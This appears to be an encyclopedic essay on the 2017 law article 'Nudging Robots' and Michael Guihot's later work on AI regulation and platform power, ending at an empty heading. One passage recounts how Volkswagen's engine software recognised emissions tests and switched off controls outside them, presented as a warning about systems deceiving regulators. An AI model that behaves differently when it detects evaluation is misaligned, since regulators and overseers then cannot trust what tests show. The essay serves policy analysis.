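# Michael Guihot's "Nudging Robots" proposals for regulating artificial intelligence

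## Who Michael Guihot is and why he and his co-authors found AI hard to regulate

*Nudging Robots* (2017) is a law journal article on regulating artificial intelligence by Michael Guihot, Anne Matthew and Nicolas Suzor, three legal scholars at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, Australia. They argue that governments have lost much of their power over how companies develop AI but must still step in. Under their proposal, governments would first signal what they expect of developers, then work with the industry until they know enough to regulate, starting with the greatest risks.

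"Nudging Robots" came early in the debate about AI law. A draft went online in August 2017. In the first half of 2018, more than a dozen countries released AI strategies, as the policy scholar Araz Taeihagh recounts in *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2021).

### The authors and the article

Guihot came to AI from commercial law. He was a senior associate at the national firm Middletons in Sydney from 1999 to 2006, then an in-house lawyer at a global alcohol manufacturer, where he handled competition law, intellectual property and compliance. In 2007 he started a small commercial firm in Sydney, which he ran as managing partner until 2010. An older QUT staff profile, *Dr Michael Guihot*, describes this career and his doctorate at Deakin University, which was on how transaction costs affect decisions about governing cross-border insolvency. Transaction costs are the costs of reaching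 and enforcing an arrangement, including finding out the facts and bargaining. They are high when a failed company has assets and creditors in several countries and no single court has authority over them all.

Competition law deals with firms so powerful that market competition no longer constrains them, and cross-border insolvency is a problem that no single authority controls. "Nudging Robots" raises both concerns about AI.

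Guihot returned to university teaching in 2010, according to QUT, and joined QUT in 2015. In 2016 he was part of a team that won a seed grant to review AI regulation. As a result, he presented "Nudging Robots" in April 2017 at We Robot, an annual conference on robotics law and policy, which Yale Law School hosted that year. The call for papers, *We Robot 2017 Now Accepting Paper Proposals* (2016), describes the conference as a meeting place for people who build and deploy robots and people who shape the law around them. Guihot is now an associate professor in the Faculty of Business and Law, though an older profile lists him as a senior lecturer. The newer profile, QUT's *Associate Professor Michael Guihot*, lists research on AI regulation and on technology companies' power over their users.

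Anne Matthew was a member of QUT's Faculty of Law when the three wrote the article. Nicolas Suzor, also of QUT, studies the governance of social networks and the regulation of automated systems. Since 2020 he has sat on the Oversight Board, which Meta, Facebook's owner, set up to review its decisions about users' posts.

Guihot and his co-authors dated their draft of "Nudging Robots" 28 July 2017 and posted it on 11 August on SSRN, a website for working papers. The final version appeared in the Winter 2017 issue of the *Vanderbilt Journal of Entertainment & Technology Law* (volume 20, issue 2, pages 385–456). The correct year is therefore 2017, although the recommended citation in Vanderbilt's online repository has 2020. The later date is almost certainly a quirk of the repository, since the recommended citation for Meg Jones's "The Ironies of Automation Law," from the journal's Fall 2015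 issue, also has 2020.

### How governments lost their grip

Guihot and his co-authors write that AI is advancing extremely fast as computing power grows, and that governments' capacity to regulate has not kept up. Taeihagh, who draws on the article throughout his survey, writes that regulators who lack information and lag behind the technology end up with laws that are "too general" or "vague" to govern it. Some of this vagueness is deliberate, because legislators avoid spelling out duties for programmers so that they can keep experimenting and improving their code. The same gaps let programmers escape responsibility for what the code does.

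Software makes the lag worse. In the 2019 policy paper *The 'AI problem'*, Jean-Paul Skeete points out that a change to hardware usually takes visible physical work, while a few lines of code can change how a machine behaves without altering its appearance. A device may therefore soon behave differently from how it did when a regulator approved it.

Guihot and colleagues attribute the lag partly to a change in who regulates. In the traditional model, a government issues commands and punishes companies that disobey. Regulation has since become "decentered", meaning that companies, standards bodies and others share control over an activity, and the state is only one regulator among many. In AI, they write, people inside the industry are among those who "have taken the lead". The Oversight Board, which Suzor later joined, is an example from a neighbouring field, where a body created by a company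 reviews decisions about what people may publish.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) also describes the existing responses to AI as a decentred regime that relies heavily on private standard setters and private auditing and certification services. It finds a technical deficit in governments' attempts to regulate AI directly, and a democratic deficit in arrangements too close to industry self-government.

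Decentred regulation can still be good regulation, though. Taeihagh cites "Nudging Robots" in his account of hybrid governance, in which industry standards operate under public oversight. This could be a sensible division of labour if the public side is strong enough to oversee industry. The article's other two causes make that harder, because government resources have dwindled while technology companies have gained power.

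Summarising the article, Taeihagh writes that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple have "huge informational and resource advantages over governments", to the point of displacing the state from its old role of distributing and controlling resources in society. He also cites the article for the view that the four resources governments traditionally use to regulate are no longer enough. The usual list in policy studies, which comes from the political scientist Christopher Hood, is information, legal authority, money and organisation. The companies can match or beat many governments on all of these except legal authority, which is hard for a government to use well when it is short of the other three.

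Guihot and his co-authors' claim about dwindling resources is best understood as one about regulators' budgets and staff. Taeihagh notes that governments greatly increased the money they pledged to AI in 2018, but money to promote an industry does not fund the agency that has to supervise it.

Regulators also know less about a company's technology than the company does, a gap called information asymmetry, and a bigger budget alone would not close it. Taeihagh explains that developers often keep their algorithms secret to protect them from rivals and attackers, and intellectual property law supports this secrecy. With machine learning, where a system derives its own rules from data, even experts may be unable to say how it arrived at a particular output, so a company cannot always give a regulator an explanation.

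Skeete describes a case of this asymmetry that involved no advanced AI. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with an engine control unit from its supplier Bosch, and software in the unit recognised emissions tests from clues such as elapsed time, distance travelled and the angle of the steering wheel. When the software detected no test, it switched off the emission controls, and nitrogen oxide emissions on the road were up to 40 times the stated test results. The test conditions were public, so manufacturers knew exactly what to prepare for, while outsiders had no access to the laboratory data for individual vehicles. Researchers gained full access to the control unit with help from car enthusiasts who modify engine settings as a hobby. This simple program deceived regulators in two jurisdictions, and a system that learns its own rules is harder to inspect.

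Regulators who depend on the companies' knowledge also risk capture, in which regulation drifts towards what a concentrated industry wants and away from the public interest. Taeihagh also cites "Nudging Robots" for the point that developers know so much more than regulators that their expertise becomes "particularly valuable" to the agencies meant to supervise them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces the danger to much the same conditions of rapid innovation, an information gap and concentrated resources, and treats digital platforms and AI tools as prime examples. Recruitment can also lead to capture, because an agency short of expertise often hires from the industry it regulates.

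### What industry put in the gap

While governments lagged behind, companies and professional bodies began to write their own rules. These codes of practice, standards and principles are known as soft law because they guide conduct but no court can enforce them as law. Taeihagh describes this trend and mentions both "Nudging Robots" and the voluntary standards of the IEEE, an international association of engineers.

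Soft law has an advantage in a fast-moving field because its drafters can revise a code far more quickly than a parliament can amend a statute, but companies may ignore it. Taeihagh adds that the codes often lack uniform enforcement standards. He also draws on Guihot and colleagues to argue that developers may apply different principles to the same technology in different sectors if guidelines multiply and nobody coordinates them with the law. Large technology companies have also lobbied on AI policy and joined government expert groups, so the firms with the most at stake have helped shape official guidance as well as their own.

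Guihot and his colleagues list decentred regulation, thin public resources and corporate power as causes, but do not say how much each contributes. They write "Whatever the reason" and go on to the result, which is that public bodies now find AI development harder to control. Their account is somewhat circular, because weak public control leaves room for industry rules, and the spread of those rules is part of the decentred regulation that they say weakens public control. The relative weight of the causes matters because each needs a different remedy. A slow legislature needs quicker procedures, an underfunded agency needs money, and an agency that does not understand the technology needs access to people who do. Their own remedy mainly addresses the lack of knowledge.

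### Why the state should still take part

Despite these difficulties, Guihot and his co-authors argue that government should not leave AI to the people who understand it. Public agencies have less authority than they had, they write, but the risks require agencies to "begin to participate in what is largely an unregulated field".

According to Taeihagh's survey, the people who profit from AI often do not bear its risks, which fall on society or on governments. A company that writes its own code of practice therefore has little reason to take full account of those risks, and nobody outside the company can make it do so. A public regulator can, at least in principle, take full account of them and require the company to do the same.

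The authors want the state to act ex ante, through rules or supervision that apply before harm occurs. The alternative is liability, which applies afterwards, when an injured person sues. Liability fits learning systems badly. Manufacturers can be liable for defects in design or manufacture, Taeihagh notes, but many of the mistakes such a system makes are ones its makers could neither foresee nor control, and it is then unclear who should pay. Very heavy liability can also discourage improvements to the technology. However, ex ante supervision requires more knowledge than liability does, since a court needs to understand only the case before it, and the authors say regulators lack knowledge.

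Product liability and privacy law already applied to some AI products in 2017, so the phrase "largely an unregulated field" needs qualification. Guihot and his co-authors call the development of AI relatively unregulated, and that narrower description is fair, because development happens before anyone has a product to sue over.

### Present harms and existential risk

Guihot and his co-authors keep their case for regulation separate from fears of existential risk, meaning a danger to humanity's survival or to its control over its own future. They write that even if such fears never come true, current uses of AI have caused enough concrete problems to justify concern about how little control anyone has. A government that finds talk of superintelligent machines fanciful can therefore still accept the argument.

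Later writers have cited the article on very different dangers. Taeihagh cites it on surveillance through personal care robots and networked medical devices, which gather personal and medical information that can pass to third parties. Skeete cites it for the argument that lethal autonomous weapons, which could select and attack targets without a human decision, pose an unacceptably high risk to people. When he wrote, he knew of no autonomous offensive weapons in use on a changing battlefield, so the danger was still partly a forecast. He also cites the article, alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the belief that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any cognitive task as well as a human, could be a "non-trivial" threat to humanity. The article therefore covers existential risk, but its argument for regulation does not depend on it.

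Guihot and his co-authors cite the risks of "runaway AI" when they explain why regulators must get involved. The phrase could mean a machine that escapes human control, or an industry that develops AI faster than anyone can supervise it. The second meaning fits the context better, since every cause they give for the difficulty of regulating AI concerns companies and governments, and none depends on a machine escaping control.

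## The proposal: signal expectations, learn from industry, regulate the greatest risks first

Guihot and colleagues designed their two steps for a government that has little money and knows less about AI than the companies it supervises. Such a government cannot write good detailed rules, because it does not yet know which details matter, and it cannot afford to inspect everyone. It can still signal to developers what it expects of them, and then participate by sending officials to learn from the people who build the systems.

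"Nudging Robots" puts binding rules after both steps, but calls for all three before AI causes harm. According to Skeete, it answers the objection that this is too early by arguing that after more than sixty years of AI research, nobody could call intervention overly precautionary. The age of the field is weak evidence, since most of that research produced nothing that needed regulating. Skeete has a better argument from finance. An online money market fund launched by the Chinese company Alibaba became the fourth largest in the world within nine months. A regulator who waits for a digital business to become large enough to matter may find that it is already too large to restrain. Regulators can use signals, like other soft law, quickly enough to act before then.

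### Signals before there is a law

Governments signal their expectations to "participants in AI development", a phrase broad enough to include universities and standards bodies as well as companies. The abstract of "Nudging Robots" does not list the means, but a minister's speech, published guidance or a notice that a regulator has begun to look at a type of product would all fit, and none of these needs legislation.

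Nissim Cohen, a public policy scholar at the University of Haifa, gives an example close to what *Nudging Robots* describes. Regulators announce at an important conference that the state sees the future in one technology, or that it considers another dangerous. The example appears in *Using Nudges to Regulate New Technologies*, Cohen's piece about an article he wrote with Hadar Jabotinsky. That article makes a separate case for nudging industry when regulators lack technical knowledge.

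Official principles for AI are a more formal kind of signal. *Tackling problems, harvesting benefits* (Folberth, Jahnel and colleagues, 2022) reviews 73 journal articles on regulating AI and quotes Kozuka, who calls such principles "a kind of state-induced self-regulation". The state publishes non-binding principles, and companies write their own rules to match. Skeete cites "Nudging Robots" for the view that any code of ethics for robots and AI must reflect a broad consensus about values. A government in a hurry to send a signal may not be able to meet that condition.

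The most likely reason for a developer to respond before any law exists is that changes cost less early on. Recording the sources of training data during collection costs a company little, but reconstructing that record years later may be impossible. If the company expects the government to demand such records one day, it saves money by keeping them now. Its customers and insurers also hear the government's signal and may start asking for the records. A company that acts early can also show officials a working practice when they begin drafting rules, and they may adopt it.

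These reasons depend on the developer believing that the government will follow through. Guihot and his co-authors think governments have lost resources and authority, so a developer who agrees has some reason to doubt the threat. The second step, learning from industry, makes a regulator's signals easier to believe, because a regulator who is visibly learning about a product is more likely to regulate it.

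Signals also do less damage than statutes when the government is wrong. Cohen accepts that regulators will choose the direction of a nudge by "gut instinct", but he points out that companies can ignore a mistaken nudge or follow only the part that suits their business. As with other soft law, though, companies can ignore a sensible nudge just as easily.

### Two meanings of "nudge"

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term with their 2008 book *Nudge*. Cohen quotes a definition in which a nudge changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". It does this by changing how a choice is presented. The standard example is a pension scheme that enrols employees unless they opt out. The financial consequences of staying in or leaving are the same as before, but more people stay in because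 people tend to keep whatever they start with.

Cohen lists several techniques of this sort for new technologies. A regulator can offer a default contract for a new financial product, which the parties can choose to change. The US Securities and Exchange Commission built a website for a fake cryptocurrency, HoweyCoin, and sent anyone who tried to invest to a page on how to recognise a fraudulent offering. Another of his examples would nudge buyers of electric bicycles through a mandate on manufacturers, who would have to print a picture of an injured rider on the box with a warning to wear a helmet.

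Guihot and his co-authors "adopt the term" nudge for governments' influence on AI developers, but what they describe meets only half of the definition. Although their signals forbid nothing, as the definition requires, a signal that law may follow works mainly by changing what a developer expects to pay or lose later, which is an economic incentive. If everyone knew that no AI law would ever pass, a government's statement of what it expects from AI developers would lose much of its force, whereas opt-out pension schemes would work as well as before.

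Signals to AI companies also differ from Thaler and Sunstein's nudges in who receives them. The nudges rely on the habits and inattention of individuals, whereas a large technology company has lawyers whose job includes reading government statements. Evidence that defaults and warning pictures change consumers' behaviour therefore does little to show whether signals will change an AI company's behaviour. The proposal's first step needs separate evidence about how companies behave when they expect regulation.

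### Learning by taking part

In the second step, public regulators "participate in and interact with the relevant industries". This step comes before any decision about where to intervene, and the authors expect regulators to learn about the industries through it and then assess the risks.

A regulator could instead order companies to hand over information. Folberth and colleagues found wide support for disclosure in the articles they reviewed, but wide disagreement about how much to require. Some writers want training data and models, while others would settle for an explanation of what an algorithm does. Several doubt that technical details would help the people who receive them understand a decision. Code is of little use to an official without someone to explain it. Regular contact with the engineers can provide that explanation and reveal things that disclosure forms don't cover, such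 as failures a company caught just before release.

In the authors' summary, regulators participate to learn, and they still decide what to regulate. Participation stops short of letting the industry regulate itself, which was judged ineffective in most of the articles reviewed. It also differs from co-regulation, in which representatives of the interested groups work out the detailed obligations through consultation.

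Regulators still need some way to check what companies tell them. Volkswagen, for example, would not have volunteered the facts about its emissions software. Skeete writes that after the 2008 financial crisis, regulators realised they could no longer rely on banks' internal systems for managing risk. Authorities in the United States and the European Union moved towards requiring all trades in listed securities to be reported, including those made off the main exchanges, and central banks began to search large streams of data for signs of trouble. Folberth and colleagues also point to legally protected whistleblowers and investigative journalism as sources of information that need no cooperation from management. An AI regulator that combined such sources with regular company contact would be harder to mislead than one that only attended meetings.

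### How far this is responsive regulation

Moving from gentle measures to binding ones resembles responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book of that name. Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant who writes on technology and regulation, describes their model as an "enforcement pyramid" of graded measures. Persuasion is at the base, where most cases should end. Warnings come next, then civil and criminal penalties, and finally the loss of a licence to operate. The regulator starts at the bottom and moves up only if the company does not cooperate. Each level makes the one below it more effective, because a company is easier to persuade when it knows that harsher measures will follow if it refuses.

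Guihot and his co-authors also prefer to start softly, though they do not use the term in their abstract. In the pyramid, the regulator already knows what it wants the company to do and becomes harsher when the company refuses. The regulator in "Nudging Robots" instead moves from signals to rules once it understands the risks, so a developer who has cooperated throughout may be the first to face binding rules if its product is the most dangerous.

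A regulator can combine the two approaches by using risk to decide which products to examine and the company's behaviour to decide how severe to be. The addition would strengthen the proposal, since signals with no penalty behind them correspond to only the bottom layer of the pyramid.

### How far it is risk-based regulation

The proposal draws much more clearly on risk-based regulation. Folberth and colleagues, following the legal scholar Julia Black, describe this as a way to prioritize regulatory activities and distribute resources according to the level of risk. A regulator defines the risks that matter, measures and ranks them, then decides what to ban, supervise closely or leave alone. "Nudging Robots" takes the same approach, and its final aim is to regulate "those areas that pose the most risk first". This is attractive to a government with little money, which can regulate the greatest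 risks without paying to regulate the rest.

The authors say regulators must have "sufficient knowledge and understanding about the target of regulation" before they can sort risks into categories. This is hard with AI partly because its risks are of different kinds. Skeete credits "Nudging Robots" with the point that an application may pose little risk to human life, for example, but a significant risk to privacy or employment. Software that monitors warehouse staff is unlikely to injure anyone, but it could rank high on a list that counted privacy. Folberth and colleagues found that writers recommended risk-based regulation especially for traditional risks such as physical or financial harm. Discrimination and damage to human dignity are harder to measure, and some of the writers wanted ethical principles to cover them as well.

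Whether a system counts as high-risk can also depend on the criterion used. Folberth and colleagues report two criteria, from 2019 and 2020. Brkan counts an automated decision as high-impact when it binds individuals and affects their rights, for example over credit or employment. Bannister and Connolly would regulate algorithms that can materially affect people or organisations on a continuing basis, but not models built for one-off decisions. If a company built a model for a one-off decision about which staff to dismiss, that decision would be high-impact under Brkan's criterion, but Bannister and Connolly would not regulate the model.

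Guihot and his co-authors offer an initial classification of AI risks drawn from the literature. They present it as a way to direct pressing issues towards further research and a deeper understanding of AI's applications and their relative risks.

The 2017 classification in "Nudging Robots" is fairly called "initial", because general comparisons across different uses of AI were scarce at the time. Folberth and colleagues found only nine peer-reviewed articles from 2016 and 2017 that took a broad view of AI and proposed ways to regulate it, compared with 55 from 2019 and 2020. Their count excluded work on single subjects such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which Guihot and his coauthors could also draw on.

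Regulators are supposed to learn before they rank risks, but an agency with few staff cannot learn about everything at once, so it needs some ranking to decide where to start. A rough, provisional classification based on published work is good enough for that purpose, provided the agency revises it as it learns.

### An illustration with three uses of AI

The following hypothetical example does not come from "Nudging Robots". A regulator has enough staff to inspect only one of three uses of AI. For each use, it estimates the chance that it will cause an accident in a given year and the number of people the accident would harm, then multiplies the two to get the expected harm per year.

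| Use | Yearly chance of an accident | People harmed | Expected harm per year | Chance of at least one accident in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 18% |
| B | 50% | 10 | 5 | 99.9% |
| C, first estimate | 0.01% | 100,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| C, corrected estimate | 0.05% | 100,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

On the first estimates, A ranks first and the regulator inspects it. But if the true chance of harm from C is 0.05%, C's expected harm is 50 and the regulator should have inspected it first. C ranks above A once its chance passes 0.02%, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is enough to make the regulator inspect the wrong one.

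Counting accidents would not reveal the mistake, because use C has a 99.9% chance of going ten years without one on the first estimate and a 99.5% chance on the second. To tell which estimate is right, the regulator has to know how the system can fail and what would prevent the failure. Developers hold most of that knowledge. A regulator who relied on complaints would do even worse and choose B, which harms somebody about every two years but has the lowest expected harm. This is the best argument for the proposal in "Nudging Robots" that regulators learn from the industry before they rank the risks.

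The arithmetic leaves some judgements to the regulator. It counts one accident that harms 100,000 people as equal to 10,000 accidents that harm ten people each, but a government might reasonably fear the single disaster more. Some of the writers in Folberth and colleagues' review would take a more precautionary approach where the possible harm is very great. The figures also measure how much harm a use causes, not how much an inspection would prevent, so "most risk first" is good advice only when inspections work about equally well everywhere. If an inspection would remove 80% of the harm from B but only 10% from A, it would spare four people a year at B and two at A. The regulator should then inspect B, although A is four times as dangerous.

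### What the outline leaves open

In its abstract, "Nudging Robots" assigns the work to "governments or public regulators" and names no agency. Many of the articles that Folberth and colleagues reviewed call for a national AI agency. Others propose a European or global body, and one recommends building up the expertise of existing agencies instead. If a government is short of experts, a single agency would keep them together. But an existing regulator of medicines or aviation already knows its industry and would have less to learn about what an AI failure could do there.

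The authors also do not say whether companies may refuse to take part. If participation is voluntary, the developers with the most to hide can stay away, and regulators will learn mainly about companies they are less worried about. If it is compulsory, the government needs a statute before the second step can begin, which takes away some of the speed that made the process attractive.

"Nudging Robots" also doesn't say when regulators should move from persuasion to compulsion. "Sufficient knowledge" is hard to recognise, because a regulator who understands this year's systems may have to start again with next year's. Waiting for it also gives companies a reason to share information slowly, since they hold most of what the regulator needs to learn before it can make binding rules. Requiring a first ranking of risks by a fixed date, even if the ranking is rough, would take control of the timing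 away from companies.

How much a regulator needs to know also depends on what it intends to do. Eighteen of the articles in Folberth and colleagues' review suggest banning some applications, and others propose requiring approval before a product goes on sale or setting standards for its design and performance. Officials can ban a use if they know only that its dangers are unacceptable, but to set a performance standard they must measure how well a system works and choose a level that competent developers can reach. A regulator following "Nudging Robots" could therefore be ready to ban one use of AI long before it could write a sound technical standard for another.

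## Guihot's later work: the book on AI and law, platform power and Australian policy

In 2017, the year of "Nudging Robots", Guihot was also developing a course at QUT with the working title "Artificial Intelligence, Robots and the Law". He used the same title for his 2020 book with Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at UNSW Sydney. The book is more about how far existing law already applies to AI than about how to start regulating it.

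### From existing law to targeted regulation

Guihot and Bennett Moses start by defining the technology. They then ask how it changes what people and organisations do, how existing law applies to those changes, and where a particular technology needs its own rules. Nicholas Korpela notes in his *Book Review* (2021) for the journal *Law, Technology and Humans* that definitions matter because some vendors sell products without AI as AI, which confuses lawyers and regulators as well as customers.

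The book has eleven chapters. The first explains technical terms, the second covers misuse and ethical principles, and the third covers theories of how to regulate technology. Chapter 4 applies tort, contract, criminal and personal property law to AI and robots. Chapters 5 to 9 cover automated decisions, privacy, liability and insurance, competition and consumer law, and work. Targeted regulation comes only in chapter 10, just before the conclusion.

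Chapter 3 covers the "pacing problem", the complaint that law reacts so slowly to new technology that a gap opens where no law applies. Darren Grayson Chng reviewed the book for the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), a British association for technology lawyers. In *Book Review* (2022), he agrees with the book that people who make this complaint forget how rarely technology operates unregulated. The book usefully corrects the 2017 article on this point. Chng adds that an industry's regulator can often amend its own rules or use soft law while the government decides what else to do. That is close to the first step of "Nudging Robots", except that the agency sending the signals already has legal powers.

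Chapter 5 covers automated decisions, which show how hard it can be to apply old law. An Australian taxpayer named Pintarich received a computer-generated letter from the tax office that seemed to release him from interest charges if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the office then asked for the interest. In 2018 a majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a legally effective decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. Much of administrative law depends on there being a "decision", so if a decision requires a human mind, people may find it harder to rely on or challenge a government computer's output.

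Chapter 7 covers liability and insurance together. This suits learning systems, because compulsory insurance can pay an injured person before anyone has worked out whether the developer, the owner or the user was at fault. Sometimes a new legal definition is enough. Software does not always count as "goods" at common law, but the Australian Consumer Law defines goods to include it, as Guihot points out in *Power and Personal Property Law in the Age of Informational Capitalism* (2022).

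Chapter 10's examples of targeted regulation include laws on automated processing, bots and autonomous weapons. Korpela reports that Guihot and Bennett Moses favour reform when existing law can no longer guarantee the rights it was meant to protect. "Nudging Robots" has no such test for when to move from persuasion to binding rules. But the test works best for harms that produce complaints and court cases, such as an unfair refusal of credit. It works less well for a system with a small chance of causing a disaster, which may infringe nobody's rights until the disaster happens.

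But Guihot and Bennett Moses do not always want lawmakers to wait for technology. According to Korpela, they argue that legislators can draft a law broadly enough to cover later versions of a product, while laws on big data and surveillance need constant review. They value ethical rules but put enforceable rights first, which is a firmer position than the 2017 proposal's early reliance on signals.

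### An introduction, and its limits

Korpela recommends the book to students, practitioners and the general public, though his praise deserves somewhat less weight because he was a colleague of Guihot's at QUT. His main reservation, like Chng's, is the book's limited depth. He says it is not a "catch all" for readers who want the finer debates of academic journals, and that law students would have benefited from case studies or practice questions. Chng found the language simple enough for non-lawyers but thought no topic was treated in depth, and advises specialists to borrow a copy before deciding whether to buy one.

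Both are right about the depth, but this is a mild criticism of an introduction. The publisher describes the book as a call to students, lawyers, technologists and regulators to engage with the issues, and as a contribution to a common language for them. At 235 pages, or about 21 per chapter, it does not cover the whole law of privacy or negligence.

Chng makes a more serious complaint, that the book gives only two paragraphs to "hardening ethical principles into legal norms". "Nudging Robots" also gives little detail on how a government turns soft expectations into law, and the book was a good opportunity to fill that gap.

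### Power that users do not notice

Guihot then turned from AI to the companies that own the digital platforms. In 2021 he and Hannah McNaught published "Platform Power, Technology, and Law", an article on consumers' powerlessness, and in 2022 he continued this work alone with the article on personal property. He calls the companies "platform entities", a term that covers the platforms, the corporations that control them, such as Google and Microsoft, and the directors of those corporations.

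Guihot argues that these companies' power comes from owning everything needed to produce value from information, including devices, operating systems, apps, algorithms and much of what users create. He compares the companies to Marx's factory owners, who owned the machines and kept what the workers made with them. Other writers had concentrated on how the companies collect and sell data about their users.

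To explain why users put up with it, Guihot uses a theory that the British social theorist Steven Lukes published in 1974. For Lukes, A has power over B when A affects B significantly and against B's interests. He distinguishes three dimensions:

- The first is open conflict, in which one side visibly gets its way. Guihot's examples include Google's threat in 2021 to withdraw its search engine from Australia if it had to pay news publishers.
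- The second is keeping an issue off the public agenda. Companies do this when they claim that their algorithms are trade secrets or send disputes to private arbitration instead of open court.
- The third is shaping what people want or think possible, so that they never object.

Guihot thinks platform entities have gained most in the third dimension. He cites the journalist Alex Hern, who spent eight hours skimming the 146,000 words of terms for 33 popular apps. He also cites the legal scholars Uri Benoliel and Shmuel Becher, who tested 500 online agreements and found 498 harder to read than the recommended standard. Users click "I Agree" anyway. Children learn to do this at school, where Apple runs iPad programmes, and by adulthood it seems normal.

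Guihot acknowledges that this kind of power is hard to prove, because there is no open conflict to observe and it may work through inaction. He therefore looks for its symptoms. John Gaventa, who studied Appalachian coal miners in the 1970s, found fatalism and learned helplessness among people who had stopped resisting mining companies and unions. Guihot sees the same helplessness in consumers' questionnaire answers, which the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) reported in 2019. One user wrote of Facebook that "it is the one that you do have to use even grudgingly".

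That user had noticed the problem, however, and said they stayed because friends and family were there. Lukes's third dimension of power does include people who can see no alternative, so the remark fits it. But the remark fits ordinary market power, which Guihot sets aside, at least as well. The difference matters for policy because users who don't realise what they have given up need clearer information, while users who are stuck need a way to leave, such as a right to message their friends from a rival service.

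### What users own and what they only license

Lawyers often describe property as a bundle of rights to use a thing, to keep others from using it, and to sell or give it away. Guihot examines what platform entities sell or provide and finds that users hold very few of these rights.

The buyer of a device owns the hardware, but the company controls the software it needs to work. Through an update, the company can change how the device works or, in principle, make it useless. In 2021 Amazon switched on a function in its Ring doorbells that joined neighbouring devices into a shared wireless network. The function had been dormant in the doorbells since about 2018, and owners who did not want it had to find the setting to turn it off.

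Users get only a licence to software, and the company can revoke that licence or rewrite its terms. Microsoft disclaims ownership of the content users create, but its terms give it a "worldwide and royalty-free" licence to copy, store and display that content to provide and improve its services. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing and storage, lets a departing customer retrieve its content only if it has paid its bills. Guihot likens this to a warehouse that keeps goods until the owner pays the storage charges.

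The examples about hardware are the most convincing, because people who pay for a device reasonably expect to control it. He overstates the restrictions on music, writing that Apple's iTunes licence limited songs to the lifetime of five computers and that the music people bought is no longer available. The limit applied to computers authorised at the same time, and customers could remove an old one to add another. Apple dropped copy protection from its songs in 2009, and people can still play them in the app that replaced iTunes. Streaming supports his point better, since listeners lose access to the music when they stop paying.

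Guihot is also inconsistent about licences. He counts Google's licence over a user's documents as a property right, but treats a user's licence as almost worthless, calling it "a mere license". A company needs some permission to store a document and show it to the people its author chooses, but that permission does not make the company the owner. He could reply that Google also controls the servers, so its licence comes with physical control that the user lacks. That would be a good argument about power, but it depends much less on property law than his title suggests.

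### What this does to the 2017 proposal

Guihot writes that competition regulators around the world are "underfunded and outlawyered by the platform entities". This repeats the 2017 argument that public regulators lack resources, but his support for it is weak. He cites a newspaper article, but the remarks he quotes from it, by the ACCC's chair, are about whether Australia needed new laws, not about money or lawyers. His better example is the US Federal Trade Commission's case against Facebook. A judge dismissed it in June 2021 because the agency had not shown how it estimated that Facebook had more than 60% of the market, so the agency's problem was its method as well as its resources. Regulators also sometimes win. US judges ruled against Google over search in 2024 and over advertising technology in 2025, although the Federal Trade Commission lost its revised case against Facebook's owner,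 Meta, later in 2025.

The 2022 article's larger change to the diagnosis concerns the role of law. Guihot disagrees with his former co-author Suzor, who had written that the law provides "almost no oversight" of platforms' decisions. Suzor's examples included section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. Guihot answers that section 230 is itself a law, and that courts enforcing one-sided terms of service are applying contract law as designed. If he is right, the state has lost less power than "Nudging Robots" suggests, because companies depend on its courts to enforce the terms that make them powerful.

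A government could therefore change what those courts will enforce without understanding an algorithm. Australia has partly done this by introducing financial penalties, in November 2023, for companies that put unfair terms in standard consumer contracts. Guihot proposes no such reform in the article. He concludes that exposing how platform entities gain power will help people resist it, which seems optimistic because the users in his evidence already knew they were unhappy.

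Guihot's account makes the 2017 remedy look weaker for the largest companies. Firms with market power often have enough political influence to resist regulation, he writes, so they have less reason to fear a signal that law may follow. Guihot also thinks platform entities do best when neither users nor regulators notice how they operate. That is a good reason for officials to learn more, but learning from these companies is also riskier, because officials who rely mainly on them may come to accept their idea of what is normal, much as he says users do.

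Guihot also writes that once a market has failed, it is probably too late to change the behaviour that gave a firm its power, which supports the 2017 case for governments to act early rather than wait. Many AI developers are also not platform entities. A small company that makes diagnostic software for hospitals cannot dictate terms to billions of people, and a regulator's signal may still worry it a good deal.

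The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has a more hopeful explanation of platform power, summarised by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. He argues that the companies are powerful because consumers like their services and side with them against regulators, but that this support is conditional. Opponents of Uber in Denmark campaigned on tax evasion and the welfare state, so people judged the company more as taxpayers than as passengers. California passed a sweeping privacy law after the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. His account fits the evidence better than a theory that users hardly notice what is happening to them. It also suggests that governments should send their signals to the largest companies when the public is already angry.

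### The legal profession and other writing

Guihot had examined a different kind of private power in *New Technology, the Death of the BigLaw Monopoly* (2019). He thinks the common prediction that technology would disrupt "BigLaw", the large commercial law firms, "blames the tool". He attributes the disruption to lawyers' monopoly on legal services, which they protect by setting their own entry requirements and regulating themselves. The monopoly let big firms charge high prices, bill in six-minute units and put off innovation.

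He identifies five pressures on these firms. Clients are resisting their fees, law schools produce more graduates than the firms need, and new kinds of legal business offer cheaper services. Software can take over work such as document review and legal research, and statutes and judgments are free online. The big firms may be speeding up their own decline, because only they have the data and money to test the new tools, which will then improve and become cheap enough for everyone else.

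Guihot then argues that computers could be better professionals than people. He writes that they do not want money and that programmers can make them put the client first. He proposes moving in five stages, modelled on those for self-driving vehicles, from software that works with lawyers to a fully autonomous legal profession.

The obvious objection is that the companies that own the computers do want money. Guihot's own 2022 article explains the danger well. A client who depended on legal software would hold a revocable licence, on terms the supplier could change, and might be no better off than with an expensive law firm. His argument about self-regulation is more persuasive and also applies to AI developers. If they help write their industry's standards, they may set requirements that keep out smaller competitors, as he says lawyers did.

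Also in 2019, Guihot published "Coherence in technology law" in the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology*. QUT lists one policy submission, "Artificial Intelligence: Governance and Leadership", which he and his colleague Matthew Rimmer wrote that year for the Australian Human Rights Commission and the World Economic Forum. The two bodies were consulting on whether Australia needed a new organisation to lead on responsible innovation in AI. "Nudging Robots" leaves open the related question of which agency should regulate AI.

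## How the proposal was received and how it stands up

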